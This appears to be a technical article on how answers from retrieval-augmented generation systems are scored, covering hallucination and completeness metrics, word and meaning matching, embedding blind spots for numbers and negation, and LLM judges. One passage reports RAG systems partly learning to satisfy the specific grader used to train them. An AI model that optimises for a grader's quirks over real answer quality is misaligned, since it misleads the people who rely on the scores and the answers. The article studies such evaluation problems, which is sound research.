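RAGCHECKER gives the invented gift-card rule and the 60-day limit similar hallucination scores, 1/5 and 1/4. RAGEval counts only the 60-day limit as a hallucination, because the gift-card rule doesn't contradict a key point. Neither approach is obviously right. The 60-day limit is certainly wrong, whereas the shop may well refuse gift cards, but a company might still not want its assistant to state rules that it can't trace to a document.

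The scores also depend on how finely the extractor splits the text. If it treated the first sentence as a single claim, the gift-card response would have two claims instead of five, so its precision would fall to 1/2 and its hallucination would rise to 1/2. The response with the 60-day limit would be one false claim, with a precision of 0. The Ragas prompt allows this because it requires only "one or more statements" from each sentence.

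Padding, by contrast, can lower the hallucination score. If the gift-card response also repeated five true and well-supported facts in separate sentences, and the extractor counted them as new claims, hallucination would fall from 1/5 to 1/10, even though the customer would still read the same invented rule. RAGEval's scores wouldn't change, because their denominator doesn't depend on the length of the response.

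A response such as "I don't know" contains no factual claims for an extractor to find, so its precision and faithfulness are 0 divided by 0. The evaluator then has to choose a value or leave the response out. RAGEval handles this case more cleanly because it counts every key point as "irrelevant".

### Completeness against the passages

Completeness doesn't have to involve a reference answer. Friel, Belyi and Sanyal (2024), in *RAGBench*, measure how much of the useful material in the retrieved passages reaches the response. Their dataset has 100,000 examples from sources such as product manuals, contracts and financial reports. GPT-4 reads each one and marks two sets of sentences in the passages, those relevant to the question and those that the response uses. The formulas work on the lengths of these sets, which Friel and colleagues measure in sentences:

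- Relevance = relevant sentences / all sentences
- Utilization = used sentences / all sentences
- Completeness = sentences that are both relevant and used / relevant sentences

Suppose the retriever returns ten sentences about the shop, four of which contain the facts about returns. The response uses three of those four and one sentence about opening hours. Relevance and utilization are both 4/10, and completeness is 3/4. If the response instead used four sentences about opening hours, relevance and utilization would still be 4/10, but completeness would be 0. This is why Friel and colleagues treat completeness as a separate score.

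A response can get full marks for RAGBench completeness and still be incomplete for the customer. If the retriever misses the sentence about refunds and the response uses the other three, RAGBench completeness is 3/3, but completeness measured against the reference is 3/4. The RAGBench score is a fair test of the generator, which can't use a passage it never received, but not of the whole system.

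Sentences are a rather coarse unit for this. The returns reference puts four facts in one sentence, and a policy page could do the same. A response of "You can return unused items" would then get a completeness of 1 because it uses the only relevant sentence. Friel and colleagues note that their formulas also work with characters or tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes). That would help if the judge marked only part of the sentence, but a fact that takes more words would then count for more.

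Relevant sentences are also harder to identify correctly than used ones. When Friel and colleagues labelled 40 examples about a Jeep manual themselves, GPT-4's labels matched theirs 94% of the time for utilization but only 78% of the time for relevance. Completeness depends on both kinds of label, and its denominator comes from the less reliable relevance labels.

Qi and Xu (2024), in *Evaluating Long-Context & Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Key Point Recall*, also start from the retrieved documents but extract key points instead of marking sentences. They score a response by how many of these points it includes. This avoids the problem with sentences that contain several facts. However, each of their 280 questions comes with five documents averaging 2,444 words, far more material than anyone would want in an answer, so the score depends heavily on which points the extractor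 selects.

With a reference, someone has already chosen which facts matter. RAGCHECKER's context utilization combines the two approaches by taking the facts that matter from the reference, then counting only the ones that the retriever found.

### Some facts matter more than others

All these formulas give every key point, claim or sentence the same weight, which can produce odd results even in carefully designed examples. One question in Zhu and colleagues' extraction prompt is whether Huaxia Entertainment's asset acquisition in 2017 was larger than Top Shopping Mall's in 2018. The model answer has three key points: Huaxia's was larger, it was worth 120 million yuan, and Top Shopping Mall's was worth 50 million.

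The response "Huaxia's was larger" fully answers the question but covers only one of the three key points, so its completeness is 1/3. Another response gives 120 million for Huaxia and 130 million for Top Shopping Mall, and concludes that Top Shopping Mall's was larger. Its completeness is also 1/3, because it covers the key point about Huaxia's amount, even though its conclusion is wrong. Its hallucination score is 2/3, because the incorrect figure for the mall contradicts one key point and leads to a conclusion that contradicts another.

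Weights could fix part of this. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations organised by the US standards agency NIST, uses "nuggets", short facts that a good answer should contain. In its track for RAG systems, the nuggets come from documents relevant to the question, so they can cover more than any one reference answer. Each nugget is either "vital" or "okay", and a response can support it fully, partly or not at all.

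Suppose the 30-day limit and the requirement that items be unused are labelled "vital", and the free postage and the refund to the original card are labelled "okay". The replies "Unused items can be returned within 30 days" and "Returns are free and the refund goes to your card" each cover two of the four nuggets, so both have an unweighted completeness of 1/2. If we count only vital nuggets, the first reply scores 1 and the second scores 0. If an okay nugget counts half as much as a vital one, they score 2/3 and 1/3.

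Allowing partial support also helps when one fact has several parts. In another example from RAGEval's extraction prompt, a single key point contains the month of a company's charity work, the three causes it supported and the effect on its image. RAGEval has to count a response that mentions two of the causes as covering either the whole key point or none of it. Partial support would give the response some credit.

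However, someone still has to decide which facts are vital, and that can depend on the user. For example, the fact that the refund goes to the original card may be vital to a user whose card has expired and minor to others.

Evaluators can also turn the essential facts into questions. Ru and colleagues describe a recall score from CRUD-RAG, a Chinese benchmark, in which a model writes questions based on the reference and then counts how many the response can answer. For the TREC track, Farzi and Dietz's *TREMA-UNH at TREC* proposes an alternative method called RUBRIC, which also uses a language model to grade text against a set of questions. A question such as "How long does the customer have?" is easy for a person to check and doesn't favour any particular wording. But a question about the refund still counts the same as one about the deadline, whatever their importance, unless the evaluator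 adds weights.

The size of an error matters too, but RAGEval's judge doesn't record it. The judge labels 20.7% as "wrong" when the correct figure is 21.6%, and it would use the same label if the response said that the bank's income had doubled. In *CRAG*, an "acceptable" answer may contain minor errors that don't make it less useful, and only a "perfect" answer has to be free of hallucinated content. This is closer to how people use answers, but it requires the grader to make the kind of overall judgement that counting was supposed to avoid.

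### Errors in extraction and checking

The examples so far assume that the extractor finds the right claims and the checker labels them correctly, but both can make mistakes. An extractor can miss a claim, invent one or drop a condition. For instance, it might turn "Unused items can be returned within 30 days" into "items can be returned within 30 days", which the reference doesn't entail.

Missed claims seem to be more common than bad ones. When the extraction step in FIRE-Bench, a benchmark for AI research agents, was checked, it had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.86, meaning that about one in twenty extracted claims was wrong and about one in seven of the claims it should have found was missed. If the extractor were equally likely to miss any claim, it would miss the gift card sentence about 14% of the time. The response would then get a precision of 1 and a hallucination score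 of 0, the same as a response without the invented rule.

If the extractor misses a false claim in the response, precision rises, and if it misses a true one, precision usually falls. If it misses a claim in the reference, responses that leave out that fact don't lose recall. Averaging over many questions reduces random errors, but it doesn't help if the extractor tends to miss a particular kind of claim, such as a condition or an exception.

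The checker can be less reliable than the extractor. Ru and colleagues tested their setup, with Llama 3 70B both extracting and checking, on an existing benchmark for detecting hallucinations. Accuracy was 91.9% for responses that a model had written without any documents, 78.4% for those based on accurate documents, and 71.8% for those based on noisy ones. The noisy case is closest to ordinary RAG, where some of the retrieved text is usually off topic. At 71.8% accuracy, if errors are independent, all five claims in the gift-card response would get the right label only about 19% of the time. Simple claims like these should be easier than average, and current models are probably much better checkers than one from 2024. Still, a difference of a few points between two systems means little unless the evaluator knows how often the checker is wrong.

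A checker that misses entailed claims distorts precision more than the hallucination score. Suppose it fails to recognise one in five of the claims that a text entails, but makes no other mistakes. A perfect response would then get an average precision of 0.8, the same as the response with the invented rule. But RAGCHECKER counts a claim as a hallucination only if the checker finds that neither the reference nor the passages entail it. If the two mistakes were independent, this would happen to only 4% of the claims in the perfect response. In practice the mistakes are probably related, since a confusingly worded claim is hard to check against any text.

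Recall also depends on where the reference answer comes from. Many of the datasets that Ru and colleagues used had only short answers, so they had GPT-4 expand these using the original passages. They kept an expanded answer only if their claim checker found support for all of it. This filter removes invented facts but not unnecessary ones. Recall then counts every claim in the longer text, including any detail that GPT-4 added to make a full sentence. A short, correct response can therefore lose marks for omitting facts that weren't in the original human answer either.

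Zhu and colleagues similarly add information from the source passages that the draft reference lacks. They then ask for key points "necessary to answer the question", which should filter out some of the excess, although the two acquisition amounts in the Huaxia example were kept.

Key points have the practical advantage of being extracted only once per question. Before testing any system, an evaluator can read the list, delete facts the question didn't ask for and split those that contain several parts. Any remaining mistake at least applies to every system in the comparison. A framework that counts claims in the response has to extract them from each one, and extraction errors may be more common for systems that write long or complicated sentences.

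## How do word matching and meaning matching grade the same answer?

Every score so far depends on deciding whether two texts express the same facts. Lexical matching counts the words or characters they share, while semantic matching compares their meaning using embeddings, entailment models or judges. On the returns question, ROUGE-L, a common lexical score, gives 0.94 out of 1 to a reply with the wrong deadline and 0.20 to a reply that gets every fact right. Semantic methods should do better on the correct reply, but several of them can also fail to catch the wrong deadline.

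Researchers still use both word matching and meaning matching. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, report three lexical scores (Match, ROUGE-L and BLEU-4) and two semantic ones (BERTScore and BEM).

### Exact match and string containment

Exact match gives a response a score of 1 if it is identical to an accepted reference answer and 0 if it isn't. Evaluators usually normalise both texts first by lowercasing them and removing punctuation and articles. A system's score is its average over all the questions.

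Exact matching suits answers of a few words that a system copies from a passage. It hardly works for full sentences, because nobody is likely to answer the returns question in the same 16 words as the reference. Even if the reference were just "30 days", the reply "You have 30 days" would fail.

String containment is more lenient because the reference only has to appear somewhere in the response. "You have 30 days" would pass, but so would "The limit used to be 30 days and is now 14". The correct reply "You have thirty days" would still fail.

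In a multiple-choice question about percentages from Liu and colleagues, the reference answer is only the letter "(C)". String matching, which checks whether a candidate contains the reference, rejects the candidate that gives the right value without the letter. It also accepts two candidates that contain "(C)" but give wrong explanations. One puts the difference at 1, and the other says the first quantity is smaller than the second when it is larger. An evaluator who only wants to know which option the system chose might accept both, but the explanations would mislead a reader who relied on them.

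Language models can make the same mistake. An untrained judge and a judge fine-tuned on a stronger model's verdicts both picked one of the wrong explanations as the best answer, while the judge trained with ConsJudge did not.

Some evaluators use a regular expression, a search pattern that can allow for small variations, to find the chosen letter or number in a response. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) compares this method and a judge with 1,200 human annotations on multiple-choice and arithmetic questions, and gives the comparison as its reason for relying on a judge even for this task.

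### How many correct answers does exact match reject?

People accept far more answers than exact match does. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) checked by hand 1,490 different answers that 12 systems gave to 301 factual questions from a popular benchmark. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that answered from memory, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgement.

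Much of the gap between exact-match and human scores came from the format of the answers. When the prompt included 64 sample questions and answers, InstructGPT's exact-match score rose by 21.3 points, to 33.9%, but its human score rose by only 4.4 points, to 75.8%. The samples apparently did more to make its answers fit the expected style than to make them correct. With the samples, InstructGPT ranked second to last of the 12 systems by exact match and first by human judgement.

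Exact match rejected 493 answers that people accepted. About half had the same meaning as a reference but different wording, sometimes differing only by a hyphen ("s block" for "s-block"). Another fifth answered questions with many possible answers, such as a request for an example of a government monopoly, and 15% were more or less specific than the reference ("1960" instead of "July 4, 1960"). About 14% were rejected because the question was ambiguous or the reference was incorrect, which a better comparison with the reference can't fix.

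Other studies also found gaps, though their size varies a lot. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) reports that a system pairing a retriever with a small generator scored 59.2% by exact match and 68.9% by human judgement. The gap was much larger in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which tested Mixtral 8x7B on DROP, a dataset with many questions about numbers. The model scored 0.1% by exact match and 60.6% according to the study's most reliable judge. Exact match fails a reply of "93.5%" when the reference answer is "93.5".

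### Token F1 and ROUGE-L

Two common lexical scores give partial credit. Token F1 counts the words that the texts share and ignores their order. ROUGE-L counts only the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. If the response has *r* words and the reference has *g* words:

- Token F1 = 2 × shared words / (*r* + *g*)
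- ROUGE-L precision = LCS / *r*
- ROUGE-L recall = LCS / *g*
- ROUGE-L F1 = 2 × LCS / (*r* + *g*)

The reference answer about returns has 16 words. A reply that changes "30" to "90" also has 16 words, and 15 of them match the reference in order. Its ROUGE-L F1 is 2 × 15 / (16 + 16), or 0.94.

A correct paraphrase scores far lower: "Send back anything you have not used in the first thirty days; postage costs nothing and your money returns to the card you paid with." It has 25 words, but only "days", "to", "the" and "card" match in order, so its score is 2 × 4 / (25 + 16) = 8/41, or about 0.20. The score would be no higher if different forms of a word counted as the same, as they do in some lexical scores. "Returns" would then match "returned", but it comes after "days" in the paraphrase and before it in the reference, so only "days" or "returns" could count, not both.

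The table adds two replies from earlier sections. Token F1 leaves out articles, as is usual.

| Reply | Facts correct | Contains "30 days" | Token F1 | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference with 90 days instead of 30 | 3 of 4 | No | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Paraphrase | 4 of 4 | No | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| "You can return unused items" | 1 of 4 | No | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Reference plus "Gift cards cannot be returned" | 4 of 4, plus an invented rule | Yes | 0.85 | 0.86 |

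No cut-off on either score would accept the paraphrase and reject the 90-day reply. The paraphrase also gets almost the same ROUGE-L score as a reply that contains only one of the paraphrase's four facts.

Real test data contains similar cases. In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) give the example of a question about how NP and co-NP, two classes of computational problem, are related. The reference is "NP is not equal to co-NP". The answer "P is not equal to NP" is about a different pair of classes, but its token F1 is 0.84. "Napoleon" scores 0 against the reference "Napoleon's". They also warn that token F1 doesn't measure degrees of correctness, so an answer that scores 0.6 isn't twice as correct as one that scores 0.3.

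### Why did GPT-4o score so badly on ROUGE-L?

Longer replies get lower ROUGE-L scores even if everything in them is true. A 64-word reply that contains all 16 words of the returns reference in order scores 2 × 16 / (64 + 16), or 0.40, however useful the other 48 words are.

This may explain an odd result in the August 2024 version of RAGEval, where Zhu and colleagues compared eight models. GPT-4o had the highest completeness in both languages, at 0.5187 in Chinese and 0.6845 in English. But it had the lowest ROUGE-L score in Chinese (0.1527) and the third lowest in English (0.2190). Baichuan-2-7B, a small open model, had the highest ROUGE-L scores in both languages (0.3262 and 0.3039) but came second to last on completeness. (The completeness figures in the previous section come from the 2025 revision and are higher.)

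Across the eight models, the rank correlation between completeness and ROUGE-L is −0.43 in Chinese and −0.14 in English. Eight models are too few to establish that more complete answers tend to get lower ROUGE-L scores, but ROUGE-L would have been a poor way to choose the model with the most complete answers among these eight.

Zhu and colleagues blame ROUGE-L, because GPT-4o did well in general rankings of models at the time. They are probably right, although their completeness scores also come from a language model. GPT-4o had drafted the reference answers, but even a model from the same family as the reference writer can use quite different words when it answers from retrieved passages.

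### BERTScore compares words by meaning

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, replace identical words with similar ones. A language model turns each token into a vector that depends partly on the surrounding text. The method compares vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and lower when they don't. It then matches each token with the most similar token in the other text. If *gᵢ* are the vectors of the reference's tokens and *rⱼ* those of the response's, all scaled to length 1:

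- Recall = the average over all *gᵢ* of maxⱼ (*gᵢ* · *rⱼ*)
- Precision = the average over all *rⱼ* of maxᵢ (*gᵢ* · *rⱼ*)
- F1 = the harmonic mean of the two, as in RAGCHECKER

Evaluators can also give more weight to tokens that are rare in the test set. In practice the scores cluster in a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues suggest rescaling them to (score − *b*) / (1 − *b*), where *b* is the average score for pairs of random sentences. If *b* were 0.85, a score of 0.94 would become 0.60. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change the ranking.

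BERTScore handles paraphrases better than word counts do. For the reference "people like foreign cars", two older lexical metrics, BLEU and METEOR, give "people like visiting places abroad" a higher score than the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore was designed for such cases. In the returns paraphrase, it can match "thirty" to "30" and "money" to "refund".

The changed deadline is harder for meaning matching to catch. The tokens "30" and "90" occur in similar sentences, so their vectors are probably similar. The score is also an average, so even if the two numbers had no similarity and the other 15 words matched perfectly, the reply would still score about 15/16, or 0.94, the same as its ROUGE-L score. Giving rare tokens more weight would increase the penalty, but only if the vectors for "30" and "90" differ enough.

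In an example from *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022), a number error that changed "seven coworkers" to "eight coworkers" raised the BERTScore by 0.28%. The researchers searched for changes that would fool BERTScore, so the example shows that such errors can go unpenalised, but not how often.

### One vector for the whole answer

A simpler semantic method turns the whole answer into one vector and the whole reference into another, and uses their cosine similarity as the grade. Some software then applies a fixed cut-off. For example, an evaluator in LlamaIndex, a popular toolkit for building RAG systems, accepts an answer as correct by default if the similarity is at least 0.8.

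In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested this evaluator with nine embedding setups. The evaluator accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong answers, depending on the setup.

This happens because people usually reverse a sentence's meaning by changing a word or two, but restate it by changing most of the words. In Frias's texts, sentences with the meaning reversed shared about 72% of their distinct words with the original, while faithful rewrites shared about 6%. In the returns example, the reply with the 90-day limit shares 88% of its distinct words with the reference, and the correct paraphrase shares 11%. If an embedding model is at all sensitive to wording, the wrong reply has a large advantage.

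Frias also audited a tool that checks whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. The tool missed all 56 changes in meaning. One change turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug", and the similarity score was still 0.9608, far above the tool's cut-off of 0.60. Changes of quantity were among the worst cases. In two sets of examples, the tool scored a faithful rewrite as closer to the original than a version with a changed quantity only 16% and 7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

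The test sets were small and had one annotator, and the results varied between embedding models. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that kept just as many of the original words, the two best setups rated the paraphrase as closer to the original 79–90% of the time. So good embeddings do contain information about meaning. But the best cut-off for texts with similar wording differed from the best one for texts with different wording by 0.11 to 0.56, so a grader that uses one cut-off for all answers will be too lenient with one group or too strict with the other.

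### Why embeddings can miss numbers and negation

In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 financial questions. Each question came with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the model had to place "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake" closer to the question than "Investor Alice owns a 5% stake". Accuracy averaged 54% across all number formats, compared with 50% for guessing. For two-digit whole numbers, like the 30 and 90 in the returns example, it was 52.5%.

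Some number formats were easier than others. The best model reached 74.2% on decimals such as 0.8, while models averaged exactly 50% on four-digit numbers. Deng and colleagues think the low scores come mainly from how embedding models are trained, because training rewards them for capturing the general meaning of a sentence or paragraph and puts little emphasis on details such as numbers.

This test is harder than grading against a reference because the model has to work out which number satisfies the question, whereas a grader only needs to notice that 30 and 90 differ. Frias's results on changed quantities are therefore more directly relevant, even though they come from fewer examples.

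Vectors can represent numbers. Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, found that the vectors older models gave to single words accurately recorded the size of numbers up to 1,000. The problem is probably that when a model compresses a whole reply into one vector, the number has little effect compared with everything the reply says about items, refunds and cards.

Negation causes similar trouble. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about scholarship funding, one with "may be available" and the other with "may very well be available". Their similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98 when it should have lowered it. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that the usual definition of semantic similarity is mainly about topic, and a sentence and its negation have the same topic.

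*This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) reports that retraining two scoring models on negated sentences made them far more sensitive to negation. The retrained models, NegBLEURT and NegMPNet, did about as well as before on other kinds of error and still missed swapped words, so this training may not help a model detect a changed deadline.

### Models trained on answer pairs

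BEM (BERT matching) is trained on human judgments of whether one answer can replace another. Bulian and colleagues collected more than 23,000 ratings of answers that didn't exactly match a reference. Raters considered 55% of the answer-reference pairs equivalent. An equivalent answer had to include all the important information in the reference without adding misleading information or too much superfluous detail.

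This is looser than strict semantic consistency, because an answer can add relevant information to the reference and still pass. For example, the raters accepted "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" where the reference was only "HIV/AIDS". The standard also isn't symmetrical, since an answer with less useful detail than the reference doesn't pass. Making BEM symmetrical lowered its accuracy from 89.7% to 84.6%.

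BEM takes the question as input along with the two answers. The question matters for an answer such as "secondary school", which means the same as "secondary school teachers" only if the question asked what kind of teachers were retiring. Methods that compare only the vectors of the two answers can't take the question into account.

On the same test, token F1 agreed with the raters on 76.0% of pairs and BERTScore on 70.3%. Choosing the best cut-off from the training data raised token F1's agreement to 82.9% but hardly helped BERTScore. A semantic method isn't automatically better than counting words, at least for short answers, where one word can make the answer right or wrong.

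BEM was trained on short answers copied from passages, so its accuracy may not carry over to full sentences. In a small experiment, it generally accepted answers that added specific details, such as a middle name or a more exact date, even though a language model could have invented them. It may therefore miss the invented gift-card rule.

### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Running it in both directions tests for strict semantic consistency. In principle, this test works well for the returns replies, because the paraphrase and the reference entail each other, whereas a 90-day limit contradicts a 30-day one. The model can also flag the gift-card rule, which the reference doesn't entail.

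A meaning-matching check can perform worse on texts outside the data used to develop it. Frias tried replacing embedding similarity with an entailment model, which scored 0.831 on the first set of texts but 0.533 on texts written separately, where 0.5 is chance. The second set had only 40 examples, so the true score could be from about 0.36 to 0.71.

Contradictions may be the hardest part of meaning matching. In *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested automated claim checking on legal answers and found that it was especially weak at detecting contradictory claims. An expert labelled only 31 of the dataset's 838 valid claims as contradictions, so the size of the weakness is uncertain. The wrong deadline is a contradictory claim, and a checker that labels it "undecided" would withhold credit for the correct deadline but fail to report a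 hallucination.

### Judges as answer matchers

A judge can take the question into account, recognise that "thirty" is 30 and convert units, all in one step. Its errors are less predictable than a formula's, and it can grade an answer too high or too low.

When Kamalloo and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge in 2023, it accepted 356 of the 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected, while BEM accepted 276. Another 47 answers, from InstructGPT, were wrong and contained unsupported information, often in long and confident explanations. GPT-4 accepted 9 of these, BEM 18, and InstructGPT, acting as a judge, 30. Exact match would have rejected them all.

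Newer tests suggest that judges are now good at comparing short answers. *ListQA* (2026) used an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, to check 3,313 items in lists written by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and a Qwen model. The model agreed with human graders on 92.8% of the items, more often than a cut-off on ROUGE scores did, and was slightly stricter than they were. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found that 27 of 54 judges agreed with people at least about as well as people agreed with one another. These included Llama 3 70B from 2024, so the best judges don't have to be very large or new.

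Accuracy depends on the type of answer. Ho and colleagues compared their best judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, with human labels on 1,288 answers. The correlation was 0.90 for answers that were numbers but only 0.35 for occupations. (The figure for occupations comes from just nine questions, each answered by eight models.)

The occupation errors illustrate the problem with completeness and additions. One question asked which profession two people shared, and the reference was "actor". A model replied "Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer", which the judge accepted and the human grader rejected. In another case, the reference was "professional wrestler, actor, and hip hop musician", and the judge accepted "hip hop artist". The judge apparently accepted answers that partly matched the reference, whereas the human graders expected the same set of facts.

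A good judge should easily catch the wrong deadline in the returns example, since only that number differs between the two sentences. A long reply with a dozen facts is harder to grade, and the high agreement on short answers may not apply to it.

### When is word matching good enough?

Lexical scores cost almost nothing to compute, and the same code gives the same result every time. Liu and colleagues note that judges that run on a company's servers cost money and can change without the evaluator knowing. Evaluators can compare a lexical score from this year with one from five years ago if the references and the normalisation are the same.

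Lexical scores can also rank systems correctly when the answers are short and copied from text. Bulian and colleagues graded three such systems by exact match, token F1 and human judgement, and all three methods ranked them in the same order. With several references per question, token F1 was within about 2.5 points of the human score for each system. With only one reference, token F1 fell by about 7.5 points for each system, which left the order unchanged.

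More flexible references help too. Kamalloo and colleagues tested seven systems on 444 questions whose references were regular expressions. The scores were about 10 points lower than under human grading on average, but the systems ranked in the same order, except for the two versions of InstructGPT.

Exact match also rarely accepts a wrong answer unless the reference itself is wrong. An evaluator can therefore accept every exact match and send only the remaining answers to a judge. Ho and colleagues found that this gave nearly the same scores as using the judge for every answer. This method saves few judge calls if most replies are full sentences, because almost none of them will match.

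Lexical scores are less convincing as a target for training, even though they can look good. Liu and colleagues trained a RAG system built on Llama 3 8B with ROUGE-L or string matching choosing the better responses, and trained another with an untrained Llama judge choosing them. Both averaged 63.63 over six tests. The first system did better on the four tests that string matching graded, and the second did better on the two that a judge graded. Each system had partly learned to satisfy its own kind of grader. (With a smaller generator, the system trained by the judge won five of the six tests, and the fully trained ConsJudge judge gave the highest average with both generators.)

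Simple string checks can also catch wrong numbers that semantic methods miss. A few lines of code can extract the numbers from a response and compare them with those in the reference. This would flag the 90-day limit whatever the similarity score. The code would need to convert "thirty" to 30 and "0.5 m" to "50 cm", and it couldn't distinguish an extra number that was an error from one that was a useful detail. But an evaluator could use the check to decide which answers a person should read.

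## Why can the criteria disagree, and how can they be combined?

Even if a judge compares meanings perfectly, the four criteria can rank the same replies differently, because a reply can avoid one fault by committing another. For example, a reply that says very little avoids errors but leaves facts out. To choose between such replies, an evaluator has to decide how much weight to give each fault. Published rules for combining the criteria weight the faults differently, and some lead to opposite choices.

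### Six replies to the same question

Four replies in the table below appeared earlier: the correct paraphrase, the reference with 90 days instead of 30, the reference with "Gift cards cannot be returned" added, and "I don't know". The short reply is "Unused items can be returned". The jumbled reply gives the right facts in an unhelpful order: "The refund goes to the original card. They must be unused. 30 days is the limit. Returning items is free."

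Hallucination and completeness are each measured as a share of the four key points, as in RAGEval. Semantic consistency is used in its strict sense, which requires the reply and the reference to entail each other. The entries in the coherence column are rough judgements.

| Reply | Hallucination | Completeness | Coherence | Semantic consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0 | 4/4 | High | Yes |
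| 90 days instead of 30 | 1/4 | 3/4 | High | No |
| Short reply | 0 | 1/4 | High | No, it says less than the reference |
| Gift-card rule added | 0 | 4/4 | High | No, it says more than the reference |
| Jumbled reply | 0 | 4/4 | Low | Yes, if the reader works out what "they" means |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0/4 | High | No |

No reply scores better than the paraphrase on any criterion, so any rule that rewards all four criteria will rank it first. The other five replies form ten pairs, and in six of them the criteria disagree about which reply is better.

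Four of the six disagreements involve the jumbled reply, which scores lower than each of the others on coherence but higher on completeness or semantic consistency. These disagreements matter less in practice because current models rarely write replies this jumbled.

The other two are harder to settle. The 90-day reply is more complete than both the short reply and "I don't know", but it is the only one of the six with a hallucination. The choice depends on how much worse a wrong deadline is than a missing one, and none of the four criteria measures that.

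RAGEval's completeness and hallucination scores can't add up to more than 1, so with four key points, only 15 of the 25 conceivable pairs of scores can occur. Only one of the 15, full completeness with no hallucination, is compatible with strict semantic consistency. If a judge reports perfect semantic consistency and a completeness of 3/4, it has either made a mistake or used a looser standard.

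### Improving one score can worsen another

Whole systems show similar conflicts. In a prompt experiment by Ru and colleagues, generators used more of the relevant facts in the passages, but their noise sensitivity also rose. The experiment covered three RAG systems and questions about writing, finance and AI research.

The prompt included instructions to be faithful to the documents and use them more fully, along with a warning about noisy or incorrect material. Faithfulness improved from 92.2% to 93.6%, but noise sensitivity also rose despite the warning.

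The definitions would in principle let a generator avoid this trade-off by taking only the right facts from each passage, but in practice a generator that takes more from a passage seems to bring in some of the surrounding material too. The experiment tested the three instructions together, so it can't show which of them raised noise sensitivity. The overall F1 score improved steadily for the systems that used GPT-4 and barely changed for the one that used Llama 3 70B, so a developer who looked only at F1 would have missed the increase in noise sensitivity.

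Retrieving more text had a similar effect. When Ru and colleagues raised the number of passages from 5 to 20, faithfulness rose from 88.1% to 92.2% and F1 from 51.7% to 53.4%, but noise sensitivity rose from 34.0% to 35.4%.

The choice between two systems can also depend on which score is used. In the main comparison of eight systems, GPT-4 with keyword search had an F1 of 50.3%, and Llama 3 70B with embedding-based retrieval had 50.2%, which practically ties them for second place. But the hallucination rate, as RAGCHECKER defines it, was 8.7% for the GPT-4 system, the second highest of the eight, and 3.3% for the Llama system, the lowest.

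### What if the reference is wrong?

A different problem is that, if the reference is flawed, the reply that scores best may not be the best answer. This appears to happen in one of the two cases that Liu and colleagues use to illustrate the strengths of ConsJudge.

The question is "What are the virulence factors of anthrax?" Virulence factors are the features that allow a microbe to cause disease. The reference answer is "Bacillus anthracis", which is the name of the bacterium itself. The judges had four candidates:

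- A describes the virulence factors as a group of proteins that Bacillus anthracis produces and that help it cause disease, but names none of them.
- B is the single word "anthracis".
- C is "lethal factor, edema factor and antiphagocytic factor".
- D is "lethal factor, antiphagocytic factor and other factors".

ROUGE-L ranks B first because B's single word is half of the reference. An untrained judge and a judge fine-tuned on a stronger model's verdicts both chose C. ConsJudge chose A, citing semantic consistency, completeness and coherence. Liu and colleagues treat A as the correct choice.

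C is the best answer to the question because it gives three of the virulence factors: lethal factor and edema factor, which are parts of the anthrax toxin, and the capsule, which protects the bacterium from immune cells that engulf microbes. C is incomplete because it omits protective antigen, the third part of the toxin, but a reader wouldn't learn any of the virulence factors from A.

It is also hard to see how A is semantically consistent with the reference. Read as an answer to this question, the reference identifies the virulence factors with the bacterium, while A identifies them with proteins that the bacterium makes. The two texts share only the bacterium's name. ConsJudge's stated reasons for its choice included meaning, but the choice looks more like word matching.

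Liu and colleagues say the untrained judge chose C because it prioritized factual correctness, and they count the choice as an error. It was an error under the rules of their test, since the judge's task is to compare candidates with the reference. But they then use such verdicts to train RAG systems. A training pair that ranks A above C would teach a generator to describe virulence factors vaguely when it could have listed them.

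No combination of the four criteria can correct for the faulty reference, because hallucination, completeness and semantic consistency all depend on it, and coherence has nothing to do with the facts. Checking the answer against the retrieved passages might help, if the passages listed the factors.

References still help judges on average. Liu and colleagues had ConsJudge pick the best of several responses and measured how often its pick was correct across three test sets. Removing the reference from the judge's prompt cut accuracy from 52.3% to 41.1% for the Llama 8B version and from 53.6% to 46.6% for the Qwen 14B version. Removing the question lowered it by only 2.7 and 0.5 points, respectively. The judges therefore relied much more on the reference than on the question, which may be why a reference that answers a different question can mislead them. The references are assumed to be correct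 in this test, so it can't identify cases where the judge should have ignored one.

Showing the reference answer can even hurt some stronger judges. In *AgentJudgeBench*, which tests judges on software tool calls instead of RAG answers, access to the correct answer lowered GPT-5.4's alignment score by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9. The paper describes this result as consistent with over-anchoring, in which judges stick too closely to the answer they have seen.

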